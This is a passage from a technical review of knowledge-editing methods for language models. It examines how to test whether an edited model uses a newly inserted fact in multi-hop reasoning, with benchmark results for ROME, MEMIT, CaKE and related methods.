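The baseline depends on the scoring method, and it can be much lower when the model has to write an answer. Ye and colleagues put EVOKE's multi-hop questions to newer models in an ordinary chat format, and a model judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with the edit. Three models averaged between 3 and 6 before editing and between 55 and 66 after editing with ROME, so prior knowledge and guessing can explain little of the gain.

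Comparing scores before and after an edit doesn't rule out that editing made the model more willing to guess, or more likely to name places of a certain kind. A placebo edit can test for this. The tester gives a fresh copy of the model a similar fact about a different invented reporter, then asks about Lindqvist. If the model answers "Norway" more often than it did before the placebo edit, the increase did not come from learning where she worked.

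A model can't already know facts about invented people and organisations, but their names can still contain clues. The name "Lindqvist" makes Norway a more likely answer than Peru before the model has learned anything about her. In *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) kept real entities and invented changes to them. They asked each model whether the old and new facts were true, and kept a pair only if the model accepted the old fact and rejected the new one. This removed about 30 percent of the pairs. It is a good check that the edit is new to the model, but a model can reject a fact and still guess one of its consequences, so the rank 4 question needs its own baseline.

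### Edit data that contains the inference

Nwadike and colleagues explain how a model's training data can make a reasoning test measure pattern completion or recall instead. A model that has seen three maths problems of a certain kind may have to reason about the fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 may be able to complete the next from a familiar pattern. If the training data includes the test problem itself, the model only has to remember the answer.

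Both problems can arise with edits. A large set of synthetic documents about a reporter in Oslo would almost certainly mention Norway. Some methods deliberately include an edit's consequences. *K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) first uses MEMIT to insert a fact, such as that Rishi Sunak is the British prime minister. It then looks up Sunak in a database of facts and adds further edits, such as "The spouse of the United Kingdom Prime Minister is Akshata Murty". A model edited this way could answer the question about the prime minister's wife from memory.

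Markowitz and colleagues tested this by leaving things out. They removed from the additional edits every link that the MQuAKE questions tested, and ran the experiment again:

| MQuAKE, correct (%) | MEMIT | K-Edit without the tested links | K-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, direct answer | 8.1 | 11.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-J, chain of thought | 12.3 | 14.8 | 17.0 |
| Falcon-7B, direct answer | 5.9 | 8.2 | 11.1 |
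| Falcon-7B, chain of thought | 12.6 | 16.3 | 18.4 |

Between 45 and 64 percent of K-Edit's gain over MEMIT remained when the tested links were left out of the edit data, depending on the model and the prompt. For GPT-J with chain of thought, the tested links accounted for 6.0 points of the gain on two-hop questions, and 1.9 points remained without them. On three-hop questions, the links accounted for 0.3 points, and 5.2 remained. This makes sense because the additional edits mostly cover two hops, so they can contain the whole answer to a two-hop question but only part of the answer to a longer one. The point gains are approximate, because the breakdown implies an average of 11.0 percent for MEMIT, but the main results give 12.3 percent.

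The gain that remained may come from practice with this type of question rather than from reasoning. After the link to Akshata Murty is gone, the model still learns other statements of the same form, such as where the United Kingdom's prime minister was born. A stricter test would remove every statement about anyone's spouse and then ask only about spouses. Even that depends on finding all the relevant text. For example, searching the documents for "Norway" would miss "Norwegian", and searching for both would miss a sentence about Lindqvist reporting from the parliament in Oslo on the country's king.

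### Links from the first entity to the final answer

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, study models that skip intermediate steps in multi-step reasoning. Suppose a model's training data often mentions the next Olympic Games and Asia together. The model can then name the host continent without first identifying the host country. If an edit changes the host country from Japan to France, the model may answer "France" when asked for the country but still answer "Asia" when asked for the continent.

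In more than two-thirds of 3,000 MQuAKE chains, the first and last entities appeared together in Wikipedia at least once. "Twitter" and "United States of America", the ends of a chain about the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, appeared together 35,435 times. "Jerry Rivers" and "Donald Trump", the ends of a chain about the head of state of Rivers's country, never appeared together.

The researchers then edited GPT-J and LLaMA-2-7B with MEND, ROME and MEMIT and asked each multi-hop question in three wordings. They counted a failure as a shortcut if the model answered every single-hop question correctly but gave the old answer to the multi-hop question. Depending on the model and method, this happened for at least one wording in 15 to 24 percent of cases. The paper describes this as about 20 percent of failures, but the figures are shares of all cases.

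An old answer doesn't prove that the model took a shortcut. The model may have worked through every step with the old host country, from the Games to Japan and then to Asia, because the combined question didn't trigger the edit. Ju and colleagues found that when the model gave the old answer to all three wordings, the entities involved appeared together more often. This fits a shortcut, but such entities also tend to be famous, and old facts about famous entities may be harder to override. The researchers also switched off units in the network that seemed to support the direct link. For LLaMA-2 edited with MEND, the share of cases with shortcut failures fell from 31 to 21 percent, but the share with at least one correct answer also fell slightly, from 25 to 24 percent. If shortcuts had been the main obstacle, reducing them should have helped more.

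With a false edit, this kind of shortcut leads to the wrong answer, so the model looks worse at reasoning than it is. The shortcut leads to the right answer when the edit reflects a real change already covered in the model's training data, or when the edit doesn't change the final answer. For example, if an edit moved the Games from Japan to South Korea, the continent would still be Asia. A tester should therefore use edits that change the final answer, and check how often the new first and last entities appear together in public text. This count is only a rough guide, because people outside a company usually don't know exactly what its models were trained on. Edits about invented people avoid existing shortcuts, but a model can still form a new one from the edit data.

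### The same answer to every question about the subject

An edit can also make a model give the new object in reply to almost anything about the subject. Zhang and colleagues call this editing overfit. After an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, the model may answer "Steve Jobs" when asked which university Microsoft's founder attended. EVOKE has four kinds of question to detect this, and the edited object is never the right answer to any of them:

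- multi-hop: "Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend?"
- same subject: "When was Microsoft founded?"
- same relation: "Who is the founder of Amazon?"
- distraction: "Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs. Who is the founder of Amazon?"

The main score is the share of questions for which the right answer is more probable than the edited object:

| GPT-J, right answer beats edited object (%) | Multi-hop | Same subject | Same relation | Distraction |
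|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 94 | 80 | 84 | 65 |
| MEND | 84 | 34 | 53 | 29 |
| ROME | 35 | 7 | 80 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 50 | 18 | 82 | 39 |

ROME and MEMIT tie the new object to the subject's name, so they do little damage to answers about other companies but a great deal to other answers about Microsoft. MEND looks better on the multi-hop questions, but this may be partly because its edits were weaker, as it passed only 54 percent of paraphrases.

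On the multi-hop questions, ROME raised the average probability of the right answer from 5 to 18 percent, so the edit helped. But it raised the average probability of the edited object from 0.3 to 41 percent. So although the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the old one on 81 percent of these questions, that is weak evidence of what it would answer.

A model with this fault scores lower on EVOKE but higher on questions whose last hop is the edited fact. The simplest control is to use only rank 4 questions whose answer isn't in the edit, such as the one answered by "Norway". When the answer is the edited object, as in "Which city did Harbour Radio's reporter work in?", the tester has to compare the score with how often the model wrongly answers "Oslo" to other questions.

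A method's settings also affect how much it overfits. Zhang and colleagues designed constraints that make the edited model behave more like an unedited one with the fact in its prompt. These raised ROME's multi-hop figure from 35 to 70 percent. On Llama-3.1-8B, Ye and colleagues found that lowering MEMIT's learning rate helped more than adding these constraints. Adding reworded versions of the edit to MEMIT's training, as many methods do, made overfitting worse, probably because the model learned to give the new object whatever the wording.

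Contrast pairs are another control. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* tests edited models on prompts where adding "not" should change the answer. For example, after an edit that makes English the first language of the actress Danielle Darrieux, the model completes both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". After 2,000 edits with MEMIT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the edited answer to 98 percent of the original CounterFact prompts and 69 percent of the negated ones. On zsRE, the figures were 96 and 87 percent.

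The paper's claim that editing methods collapse on all four of its datasets is an overstatement. On WikiCounterFact, for example, the model gave the edited answer to 78 percent of the original prompts and only 6 percent of the negated ones. Language models can struggle with negation in general, and an unedited model might well answer "French" after "is not", so this test too needs a baseline from before the edit.

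In a related test from the same paper, the model judges whether the edited statement is true. Qwen2.5-7B edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 93 percent of CounterFact prompts but got 37 percent of these true-or-false questions right, which is worse than guessing. The model may be rejecting the new fact, or it may tend to answer "false" to any statement. Pairing each statement with one that is false after the edit would distinguish these explanations. As the paper acknowledges, passing such tests doesn't show that an edit rests on real understanding. A model could handle "not" correctly and still be unable to combine two facts.

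### Questions the edit must not change

Checking that a model isn't repeating the edited object everywhere requires questions whose answers should stay the same, and a reliable way to score them. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (January 2026) criticises the usual specificity scores on three grounds. The dataset's answer may differ from the one the model gave before the edit. The model may also word the right answer differently, such as "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Finally, the scores give credit for tokens that are easy to guess, as teacher forcing does in tests of efficacy.

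The researchers tested unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 specificity questions from zsRE. Its answer was consistent with the dataset's on only 33 percent of them, and just 0.5 percent of those consistent answers matched the dataset's tokens exactly. Under teacher forcing, the model scored 40.6 percent on the questions it could answer and 37.6 percent on those it couldn't, so the score barely reflected whether it knew the answer.

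These scores also fail to detect large changes in a model's predictions. MEMIT has a setting that controls how strongly it protects other knowledge. When the researchers varied it by a factor of 10,000, the teacher-forced score on zsRE stayed between 39 and 43 percent, slightly above the unedited model's 38.5 percent. Over the same range, the share of questions for which the edited and unedited models had the same most probable next token fell from 83 to 29 percent. With RLEdit, the teacher-forced score was 36.7 percent, also close to the unedited model's, but the most probable next token was the same for fewer than 2 percent of questions.

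The proposed replacement compares the model with itself. It takes the k most probable tokens at the end of the question, before and after the edit, and measures the overlap:

overlap = (number of tokens in both lists) / k

Comparing the edited model's next token with the original's needs no answer key and works even if the original model was wrong. But it covers only one position, so a model that used to start with "Oslo" and now starts with "She worked in Oslo" seems to have changed its answer. An editor that does nothing would also get a perfect score. WISE came close to this on CounterFact, where the edited model agreed with the original on 98 percent of next tokens but gave only 18 percent of the new answers.

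Overlap also doesn't show what the new answer is. A model that now outputs "Steve Jobs" and one that now outputs nonsense can have the same score, but only the first output is a sign of overfitting. The tester should therefore measure the overlap, then count how many of the changed answers contain the edited object.

### Wrong answers after a sound edit

The opposite mistake is to blame the edit for a failure that comes from a missing second fact or from weak reasoning in general. Testing each hop separately identifies missing facts. In the tests by Ju and colleagues, at least one single-hop question failed in 25 to 44 percent of cases, so the multi-hop question couldn't fairly test reasoning in those cases. Single-hop questions also have limits, because a model may recall a fact in one wording but not in another. The tester should ask each question in a separate conversation, because a model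 that has just written "Oslo" no longer has to recall it.

The in-context ceiling shows whether the model can combine the facts at all, but Li and Goyal found that models can answer wrongly even with the new fact in the prompt. They wrote 60 questions that don't name the entity whose facts have changed but are likely to lead the model to mention it. For example, a model that has learned that H&M left Russia might still recommend its shops to someone in Moscow. After training on news articles about the changes, the models' answers agreed with the new fact at most 3 percent of the time. With the right passages in the prompt, 70 percent of answers agreed with the new fact and 25 percent still agreed with the old one. Most of the failures after training therefore come from how the models learned or recalled the change.

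The distribution of scores can also help. When Ye and colleagues edited Qwen3.5-9B with ROME, 57 percent of the multi-hop answers received full marks from the judge and 24 percent received none. They interpret this as the model either using the new fact throughout or not using it at all. Some of the zeros might instead result from Qwen3.5 lacking the second fact, and only testing the hops separately would show how many.

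### One question from start to finish

The question "In which country did Mara Lindqvist work in 2022?" has the advantage that its answer, Norway, isn't in the passage. Before editing, the tester asks the unedited model the question many times and notes how often it says "Norway". The tester also removes from the edit data any text that connects Lindqvist or Harbour Radio with Norway. After editing, the checks are as follows:

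| Check | Question or change | Result if the model reasons |
|---|---|---|
| First hop | "In which city did Mara Lindqvist work in 2022?" | Oslo |
| Second hop | "Which country is Oslo in?" | Norway |
| Combined question | "In which country did Mara Lindqvist work in 2022?" | Norway, much more often than before |
| Changed edit | Edit a fresh copy with "Lima" in place of "Oslo" and ask again | Peru |
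| Held-out form | "What currency is used in the city where Mara Lindqvist worked in 2022?" | Norwegian krone |
| Same subject | "Where was Mara Lindqvist born?" | Same as before the edit |
| Same relation | "In which country did Tom Ashby work in 2022?" | Same as before the edit |

If the model gets either hop wrong, the combined question can't test whether it reasons. If it gets both hops right but answers "Oslo" to the combined question, it is probably repeating the edited object, and it should also answer "Oslo" when asked about her birthplace. If it answers "Norway" after both versions of the edit, it is guessing from her name or using some other link that doesn't involve the city.

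The changed edit is the most informative check, because guessing and stored links to Norway can't produce "Peru". However, it requires a second edit and a second copy of the model, and it works only if the tester has cleaned both sets of edit data equally well. A tester can't learn much about an editing method from one passage, and would need to repeat all this for many invented people and cities, including cities less famous than Oslo.

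A model that passes every check might still not be reasoning when it answers. It could have connected Lindqvist with Norway during training, because it already associated Oslo with Norway, and stored the result. That would count as reasoning under the definition above, but it would have happened before the question was asked. To find out, the tester could make a further edit that moves Oslo to Denmark. A model that combines the two facts when asked should now answer that Lindqvist worked in Denmark, while one that stored the result would still answer Norway. However, an answer of "Norway" could also mean that the new edit failed to generalise.

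### Whether written reasoning settles the matter

A seemingly simpler approach is to have the model write out its reasoning and then read it. Nwadike and colleagues recommend this because it is hard to tell from a final answer how the model produced it. They want testers to check that the written steps are valid and that they are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model actually reached its answer.

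Edited models often write out the right steps. Ye and colleagues sorted Qwen3.5-9B's correct answers to multi-hop questions by their form. After editing with ROME, the model stated the first hop and then the second in 81 percent of them, compared with 75 percent before editing. In the rest, it gave only the final answer, or gave it first and explained the first hop afterwards. An explanation that comes after the answer can't have helped produce it, although the model may have made the same inference internally.

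A model's written steps may not have produced its answer, even when they come before it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, cut off models' written reasoning at different points and made them answer immediately. On school maths problems, a model with 32 billion weights could solve about a fifth of the problems in several languages before writing any reasoning. As more of the reasoning was made visible, many of the answers that became correct did so before the text had stated them. This early success largely disappeared on competition problems, which suggests that the written steps matter more when a problem is hard. Liu and colleagues also found signs that the models had memorised some of the problems. Two-hop questions about famous places are probably more like the easier problems, where a model can work out or recall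 the answer before it writes anything.

A tester can apply the same method to Lindqvist by stopping the model before it writes "Oslo" and asking for the country. If the model still answers "Norway", it didn't need to write the city down, but it could have either inferred the country internally or retrieved a stored link between Lindqvist and Norway. The tester could also replace "Oslo" with "Lima" in the model's reasoning and let it continue. An answer of "Peru" would show that the model uses what it has written, but not that it could have recalled Oslo by itself, since the tester supplied the city.

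Written reasoning is more useful for explaining failures. If the model writes that Lindqvist worked in Bergen, or that Oslo is in Sweden, the tester can see which fact to check. For correct answers, the changed edit is still the stronger test because it shows whether the answer depends on the new fact. It also works when the model writes only one word.

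## Why a recalled fact often fails in reasoning

An edited model may correctly name the city where Mara Lindqvist worked in 2022, and the country that city is in, but still fail when asked in a single question which country she worked in that year. Researchers have looked for the cause in the text used for the edit, in the layers that store the fact, and in how much training the model has had in combining facts. Most remedies change several of these at once, so a remedy's success doesn't by itself show which one caused the failure.

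### Repetition, paraphrase and worked examples

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Memorizing is Not Enough*, varied the form of the training text but kept the amount fixed, with each new fact appearing 20 times. Their benchmark, DeepKnowledge, contains 109,860 invented facts about invented people and places, such as a town called FrankTown, and 26,477 real facts that LLaMA-3-8B could already recall. They trained LLaMA-3-8B further on new facts, mixed with an equal amount of general instruction data.

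DeepKnowledge has four levels. In the paper's illustration, the new facts are that Mercy's spouse is Mark and that Mark was born in 1960:

- Recall: "Mercy's spouse is ___"
- Extraction: "Who did Mercy marry?"
- Reasoning: "When was Mercy's spouse born?"
- Association: "Who is older, Mark or Trump?"

The recall and extraction levels in DeepKnowledge match ranks 1 and 2. Its other two levels divide rank 4 into questions that need only new facts and questions that also need something the model already knew. DeepKnowledge has no level that matches rank 3.

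The table shows results for invented facts. The recall and extraction prompts had no examples, while the reasoning prompts had three worked examples and an instruction to write a chain of thought.

| Training text, score (%) | Recall | Extraction | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence repeated | 97.7 | 19.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Rewritten in varied styles | 93.7 | 63.7 | 43.3 | 31.3 | 25.3 |
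| Rewrites plus one-step questions and answers | 92.0 | 65.7 | 53.0 | 34.3 | 32.3 |
| Rewrites plus one-step questions with worked reasoning | 97.3 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 41.0 | 49.3 |

After plain repetition of the facts, the model answered nearly every cloze (fill-in-the-blank) question but only a fifth of the reworded questions. Its recall also fell from 97.7 to 40.3 percent when three example questions came before the cloze question. Rewriting each fact as news, dialogue, song lyrics and other forms more than tripled the extraction score with no extra exposure. In a separate test, extraction improved with up to four different wordings, and a fifth made no further difference.

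Varied wording helped reasoning less. On two-step questions, the model trained on rewrites scored 31.3 percent, and worked one-step examples raised this to 41.0 percent. Even with the best of these texts, the model scored well below the 64.0 percent it had reached, before this training, on two-step questions about facts it already knew.

A model can guess the answers to some of these questions. A random guess is right half the time on "Which region has a smaller population?" followed by two names, but "When was Mercy's spouse born?" offers no candidates. Xu and colleagues score reasoning questions by the initials of the option the model picks, but don't report the number of options or the share of questions that are comparisons. If comparisons were more common among the three-step questions, that would explain why the model scored higher on them than on two-step questions after worked examples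 (49.3 against 41.0 percent).

The score of 3 percent after repetition is also misleading, because the same model got 25.3 percent of two-step questions right when it answered directly, without a chain of thought, after three examples. That was more than the model trained on worked reasoning (21.0 percent). Repetition seems to have damaged the model's ability to write out its reasoning, and the worked examples seem to have protected or taught that ability. Results with different proportions of general data also suggest this. When new facts outweighed general data by two to one, the model trained on worked reasoning scored 79.0 percent on one-step questions and zero on two-step questions, probably because it had learned to stop after one step. With the proportions reversed, it scored 64.3 and 54.3 percent.

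Association questions, which mix new and old facts, were often easier than reasoning questions, which use only new ones, even though association is supposedly the deepest level. This is probably because association questions depend on fewer newly learned facts. After training on rewrites, the model correctly answered 49.7 percent of two-step association questions and 31.3 percent of two-step reasoning questions. Worked reasoning didn't improve the two-step association score (48.3 percent), but it raised the three-step association score from 27.0 to 38.0 percent.

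### Facts that the model looks up in later layers

A second explanation is that the edit may be in the wrong layers. Locate-then-edit methods usually change early or middle layers, which *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* argues is the wrong place for some multi-hop questions. Its example is an edit that changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model answers "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship.

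According to the paper, GPT-J, which has 28 layers, handles the Picasso question roughly as follows:

1. The model works out that Picasso's country is Spain.
2. Information about Spain builds up at the last word of the question, peaking in layers 15 to 17.
3. Layers 17 to 21 use it to look up the capital.
4. The answer peaks in layers 21 to 24.

The word "Spain" never appears in the question, so nothing triggers the edit in the early layers. By the time the model has identified the country, the computation is past the edited layers, and the later layers still output Madrid. This implies that the model can retrieve the same fact from two places.

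To follow these steps, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts the internal state at each layer into word probabilities. They then suppressed the middle entity (Spain, in the example) at the last word in layers 17 to 19, which lowered the probability of the final answer. Suppressing a random word had no significant effect. In single-hop questions, the answer largely didn't depend on such a signal.

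If this account is right, the edited fact's position in the chain should matter. After edits with PMET, a locate-then-edit method related to MEMIT, GPT-J correctly answered 64.3 percent of two-hop questions when the edited fact came first and 2.9 percent when it came second. ROME showed the same pattern in the tests by He and colleagues.

Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, tested the opposite prediction as well. An edit to late layers should do worse when the edited fact comes first, because the model has already used the old fact by then. ROME edits an early layer and WISE a late one:

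| Correct (%) | Edited fact first | Edited fact second |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, ROME | 16.7 | 7.8 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, WISE | 49.9 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ROME | 10.6 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WISE | 8.3 | 33.6 |

All four differences go in the predicted direction, although the difference for ROME on Qwen2.5 is only about 2 points. But on LLaMA-3, WISE beat ROME by 33 points even when the edited fact came first, where an edit to a late layer should be at a disadvantage. Other differences between the two methods evidently matter more than which layer they edit.

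Yao and colleagues also found that unedited models can fail to connect two facts they know. They took two-hop questions for which LLaMA-3 knew both facts and looked for the middle entity at the last word of the question. They found it in 68 percent of the questions the model answered correctly, where it first appeared at layer 13 of 32 on average. When the model failed the question and every other question that used the same second fact, they found the middle entity in only 18 percent of cases, and it first appeared at layer 21 on average. When the model failed the question but could use the second fact in others, they found the middle entity in 60 percent of cases, though perhaps too weakly represented to trigger the second step.

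Interventions supported this distinction. Copying the middle entity's representation to the last word usually worked best on questions where it had been missing. Where the entity was present, it worked better to feed the existing state back into an earlier layer so the model could process it again. An edit can therefore fail at a step that was already unreliable before the edit.

### Editing the later layers

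IFMET, the remedy in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall*, makes a second edit in later layers, using a two-hop prompt such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is", with Hartford as the target. On 3,000 MQuAKE cases, GPT-J's score for direct answers rose from 11.2 percent with PMET to 23.0 percent with IFMET. When the edited fact came late in the reasoning chain, the score rose from 6.5 to 33.4 percent.

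Some of that gain may come from repeating the edited object, which is the target of IFMET's two-hop prompts, or from overlap with the test, since the researchers built the prompts from MQuAKE's own facts. But repeating the edited object can't explain why the score for edits early in the chain also rose, from 12.1 to 20.2 percent.

CaKE, the method from Yao and colleagues, avoids this problem by using arbitrary facts for practice. Suppose an edit makes someone a citizen of Japan. In one training task, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model must give the page that mentions this person's country. It has to recall the edited fact early and then use it. In another task, three people wear different colours and the model must give the citizenship of the person in green, so it needs the edited fact late. The page numbers and colours don't reveal answers to the benchmark's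 questions. CaKE trains on these tasks with LoRA across all layers.

| MQuAKE-CF, correct (%) | Single hops | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, ROME | 86.8 | 17.6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, IFMET | 81.9 | 23.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, LoRA on the bare facts | 66.0 | 27.6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, CaKE | 90.6 | 57.3 |
| LLaMA-3-70B, LoRA on the bare facts | 93.1 | 53.2 |
| LLaMA-3-70B, CaKE | 93.5 | 65.4 |

The IFMET figures come from a reimplementation by Yao and colleagues, so they may understate the method's performance. CaKE's advantage is too large for errors in MQuAKE to explain, since CaKE scored 57.1 percent on the corrected version.

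However, CaKE doesn't test the explanation about layers in isolation. The unedited LLaMA-3-8B scored 27.0 percent on multi-hop questions, apparently graded against the original answers. A method that only put the new fact in the right layers should return the model to about that score. CaKE more than doubled it, so the training must also have made the model better at combining facts. The larger model needed less of this help, and CaKE's lead over plain LoRA shrank from 30 points to 12.

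### The gap between knowing and using

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, followed models through training to see when a memorised fact becomes usable. They took facts from a biomedical database (STaRK-Prime) and a database about academic publications (STaRK-MAG). Before training, six models with 1 to 8 billion weights could answer at most 6 percent of direct questions about these facts.

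The training data contained only direct questions, such as "Which gene or protein is expressed in embryo?" (IGFBP3) and "Which drug targets the gene or protein IGFBP3?" (mecasermin). The test used chaining questions, such as which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo. It also used intersection questions, where the answer must meet two conditions, such as which protein carries two given drugs.

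After training on 1,000 facts together, every model recalled at least 97 percent of them. On chaining questions, the models scored 8 to 18 percent with the biomedical facts and 5 to 8 percent with the academic ones. Intersection scores were much higher, from 77 to 98 percent, but this is weak evidence of reasoning. The answer to an intersection question is often the answer to both direct questions in training, so the model can repeat it. Mecasermin, the answer to the chaining question, also appears in training, but only in reply to a question that names IGFBP3.

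In smaller runs, Dai and colleagues trained a model on only the facts behind one question. With LoRA, the models memorised these facts after about 10 passes through the data. In about a third of runs, they also answered the chaining question, typically about five or six passes later. The researchers attribute the failures in the other runs to a weak training signal, because once a model answers the direct questions correctly, its error is close to zero and further training barely changes the weights.

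To check whether the models that failed had the information, they copied a model's internal state at the entity's name ("embryo", in the example) from one layer into another, then let the model continue. This method, which they call self-patching, adds no information, so a newly correct answer suggests that the information was already in the model, but in a layer where the rest of the computation couldn't use it. On the biomedical questions, self-patching raised the models' chaining scores from 8–18 percent to 32–54 percent. Copying into middle layers, from either earlier or later ones, worked best.

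These gains are probably too high. A question counted as recovered if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, which makes 1,296 pairs. As a control, the researchers copied in states from unrelated questions, which raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 11.4 to 18.4 percent, compared with 54.2 percent for self-patching. But the control copied only between matching layers, so it had 36 chances instead of 1,296. A comparison of positions is more convincing. On about 500 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered incorrectly, copying the state at the entity's name recovered 64 percent, compared with 14 percent at a random position.

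The remedy, layer-wise representation self-distillation (LRSD), makes a middle layer resemble a later one during training. For each token of the entity's name, write h_mid for the state halfway through the network and h_late for the state three-quarters of the way through. The training loss becomes

L = L_answer + λ × average of ‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

where L_answer is the usual loss on the answer and λ sets the strength of the extra term. Only the middle state moves towards the later one, and the model never sees a chaining question in training.

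| Chaining questions, correct (%) | Ordinary training | LRSD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6 | 18.7 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 13.2 | 15.7 |

LRSD is useful evidence because it changes the model's internal states without changing the training text. Applying its penalty to the words just before the name brought no gain. Direct recall stayed at about 98 percent, but even the best model failed more than four-fifths of the questions that required chaining facts.

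The pilot runs also make the mechanism less clear. On Qwen2.5-3B, pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 gave 15.3 percent, and pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 gave 15.9 percent. If LRSD worked only by making information from late layers available earlier, the second version shouldn't have helped. It may have helped because early layers also contain usable information, as Dai and colleagues found.

### Training on stories and multi-step questions

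Much of this work uses chains of facts, but people also reason by comparing, sorting and counting. *Propagation and Pitfalls* (Hua, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReCoE, a benchmark of 5,037 questions covering six such types of reasoning. For superlatives, comparisons and sorting, it creates false facts by swapping true ones between two subjects, such as the records of two hockey teams. For counting, addition and subtraction, it alters the facts behind the answer. An edit succeeds if the model switches from the original answer to the one that follows from the false facts.

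Researchers edited Tülu models, which derive from Llama, and read the models' chains of thought. Every editing method they tested made the models worse at recalling relevant facts while reasoning. MEMIT also made the models' text incoherent, so some of its failures on reasoning questions came from general damage to the models.

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (February 2026) reports much better results on ReCoE. Its method has three steps:

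1. Gemini 3, a Google model, writes a short news story that explains how the new fact came about.
2. The model to be edited writes questions that need the new fact as an intermediate step, such as asking for the slogan of the company that a newly appointed executive runs.
3. As in SIDE, the edited model (the student) learns to imitate a copy (the teacher) that has the text, here the story, in its prompt.

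The third step minimises the difference between the two models' probabilities for each answer r to a question q, given the story c:

KL( p_teacher(r | c, q) ‖ p_student(r | q) )

The KL divergence is zero when the student, without the story, assigns the same probabilities as the teacher that can read it.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1-70B without a chain of thought. Despite its name, in-context editing (ICE) also trains the weights, and the model answers without the fact in its prompt. "Direct" is a control that uses the same stories and teacher but asks only reworded questions about the fact itself.

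| Scheme and example, correct (%) | AlphaEdit | ICE | Direct | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative: the largest city in British Columbia | 19.5 | 23.4 | 57.5 | 70.5 |
| Comparative: which of two teams has won more Stanley Cups | 59.6 | 67.1 | 71.9 | 84.7 |
| Sorting: three cities in order of size | 36.5 | 57.4 | 61.0 | 78.0 |
| Counting: the number of Beethoven's symphonies | 50.2 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.3 |
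| Aggregation: total states and provinces in three countries | 46.0 | 54.0 | 65.3 | 82.7 |
| Subtraction: how many more provinces Mexico has than Canada | 50.2 | 53.3 | 72.8 | 82.8 |
| All questions | 43.2 | 54.1 | 65.0 | 77.9 |

The test used only the 1,408 questions that both models could answer before editing, so a general inability to sort or subtract can't explain the low scores. Guessing may explain some of the higher scores, because when a question names two teams, a model that abandons its old answer has only one other to give. AlphaEdit did best on comparisons and worst on superlatives, where the question doesn't list the candidates. Counting questions may involve little reasoning, because an edited fact can already contain the number.

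The direct control, which had no multi-step practice, beat AlphaEdit by 21.8 points. Adding multi-step questions gained another 12.9, giving the full method a lead of 34.7. How the model learns the answers also matters a lot. On the same kind of direct questions, learning from a teacher that had read the story scored 65.0 percent, while ordinary fine-tuning on the bare answers scored 29.7.

The form of the new fact mattered most when a student model learned to imitate a teacher model's written reasoning. On ReCoE, Qwen3-32B scored 78.1 percent with a chain of thought when the teacher reasoned from stories, but only 7.6 percent when the teacher was given bare facts. The teacher's reasoning sometimes included a remark that the user wanted it to accept a fact that conflicted with real-world knowledge. The student apparently learned to treat the fact as an assumption for one question.

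Qwen3 could also recall a false fact and then reject it. In one case, it produced the edited fact about whom Harry Kendall Thaw had married while reasoning, then labelled it fictional and reverted to its earlier knowledge. After training on multi-step questions with only the final answers as targets, the model correctly answered 89.0 percent of MQuAKE's multi-hop questions directly but only 43.6 percent with a chain of thought. For realistic updates about invented officials and executives, a chain of thought instead raised the score from 71.9 to 99.0 percent on 32 questions that each needed several of the updates.

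### How the causes combine

The explanations predict different scores at each rank. The predictions below are inferences, especially for rank 3, because none of these studies tests dated questions:

| Cause | Ranks 1 and 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4, direct answer | Rank 4, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text too uniform | Rank 1 high, rank 2 low | Low | Low | Low |
| Fact missing from later layers | Both high | High if the question names the subject | Low when the edited fact comes late in the chain | High |
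| Little practice at combining facts | Both high | High | Low, even for facts known before the edit | Higher, if the model can write out the steps |
| Model rejects the fact | Both high | High | Can be high | Lower than the direct answer |

The repetition in DeepKnowledge fits the first row, and PMET's scores by position fit the second. The second row also predicts that an early-layer edit should work at any hop when the steps are written out, but chain of thought raised PMET's score on MQuAKE only from 11.2 to 17.0 percent. After editing with AlphaEdit, Qwen3 gave the edited answer to 97.6 percent of direct questions about false facts, but to only 35.5 percent of the same questions when it reasoned first. Missing facts in later layers can't explain that drop, because these questions have only one hop.

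Reaching all the layers isn't enough either. Dai and colleagues trained LoRA weights in every layer and still got chaining scores below 20 percent. The training text seems to determine which layers learn the fact, because a direct question gives the model no reason to change the layers that handle later hops. An experiment with IFMET supports this. On part of MQuAKE, the researchers followed the usual edit to GPT-J with a second one, varying its prompt and its layers:

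| Second edit | Multi-hop questions correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None (PMET) | 15.9 |
| Direct prompt, later layers | 17.7 |
| Two-hop prompt, early layers | 15.1 |
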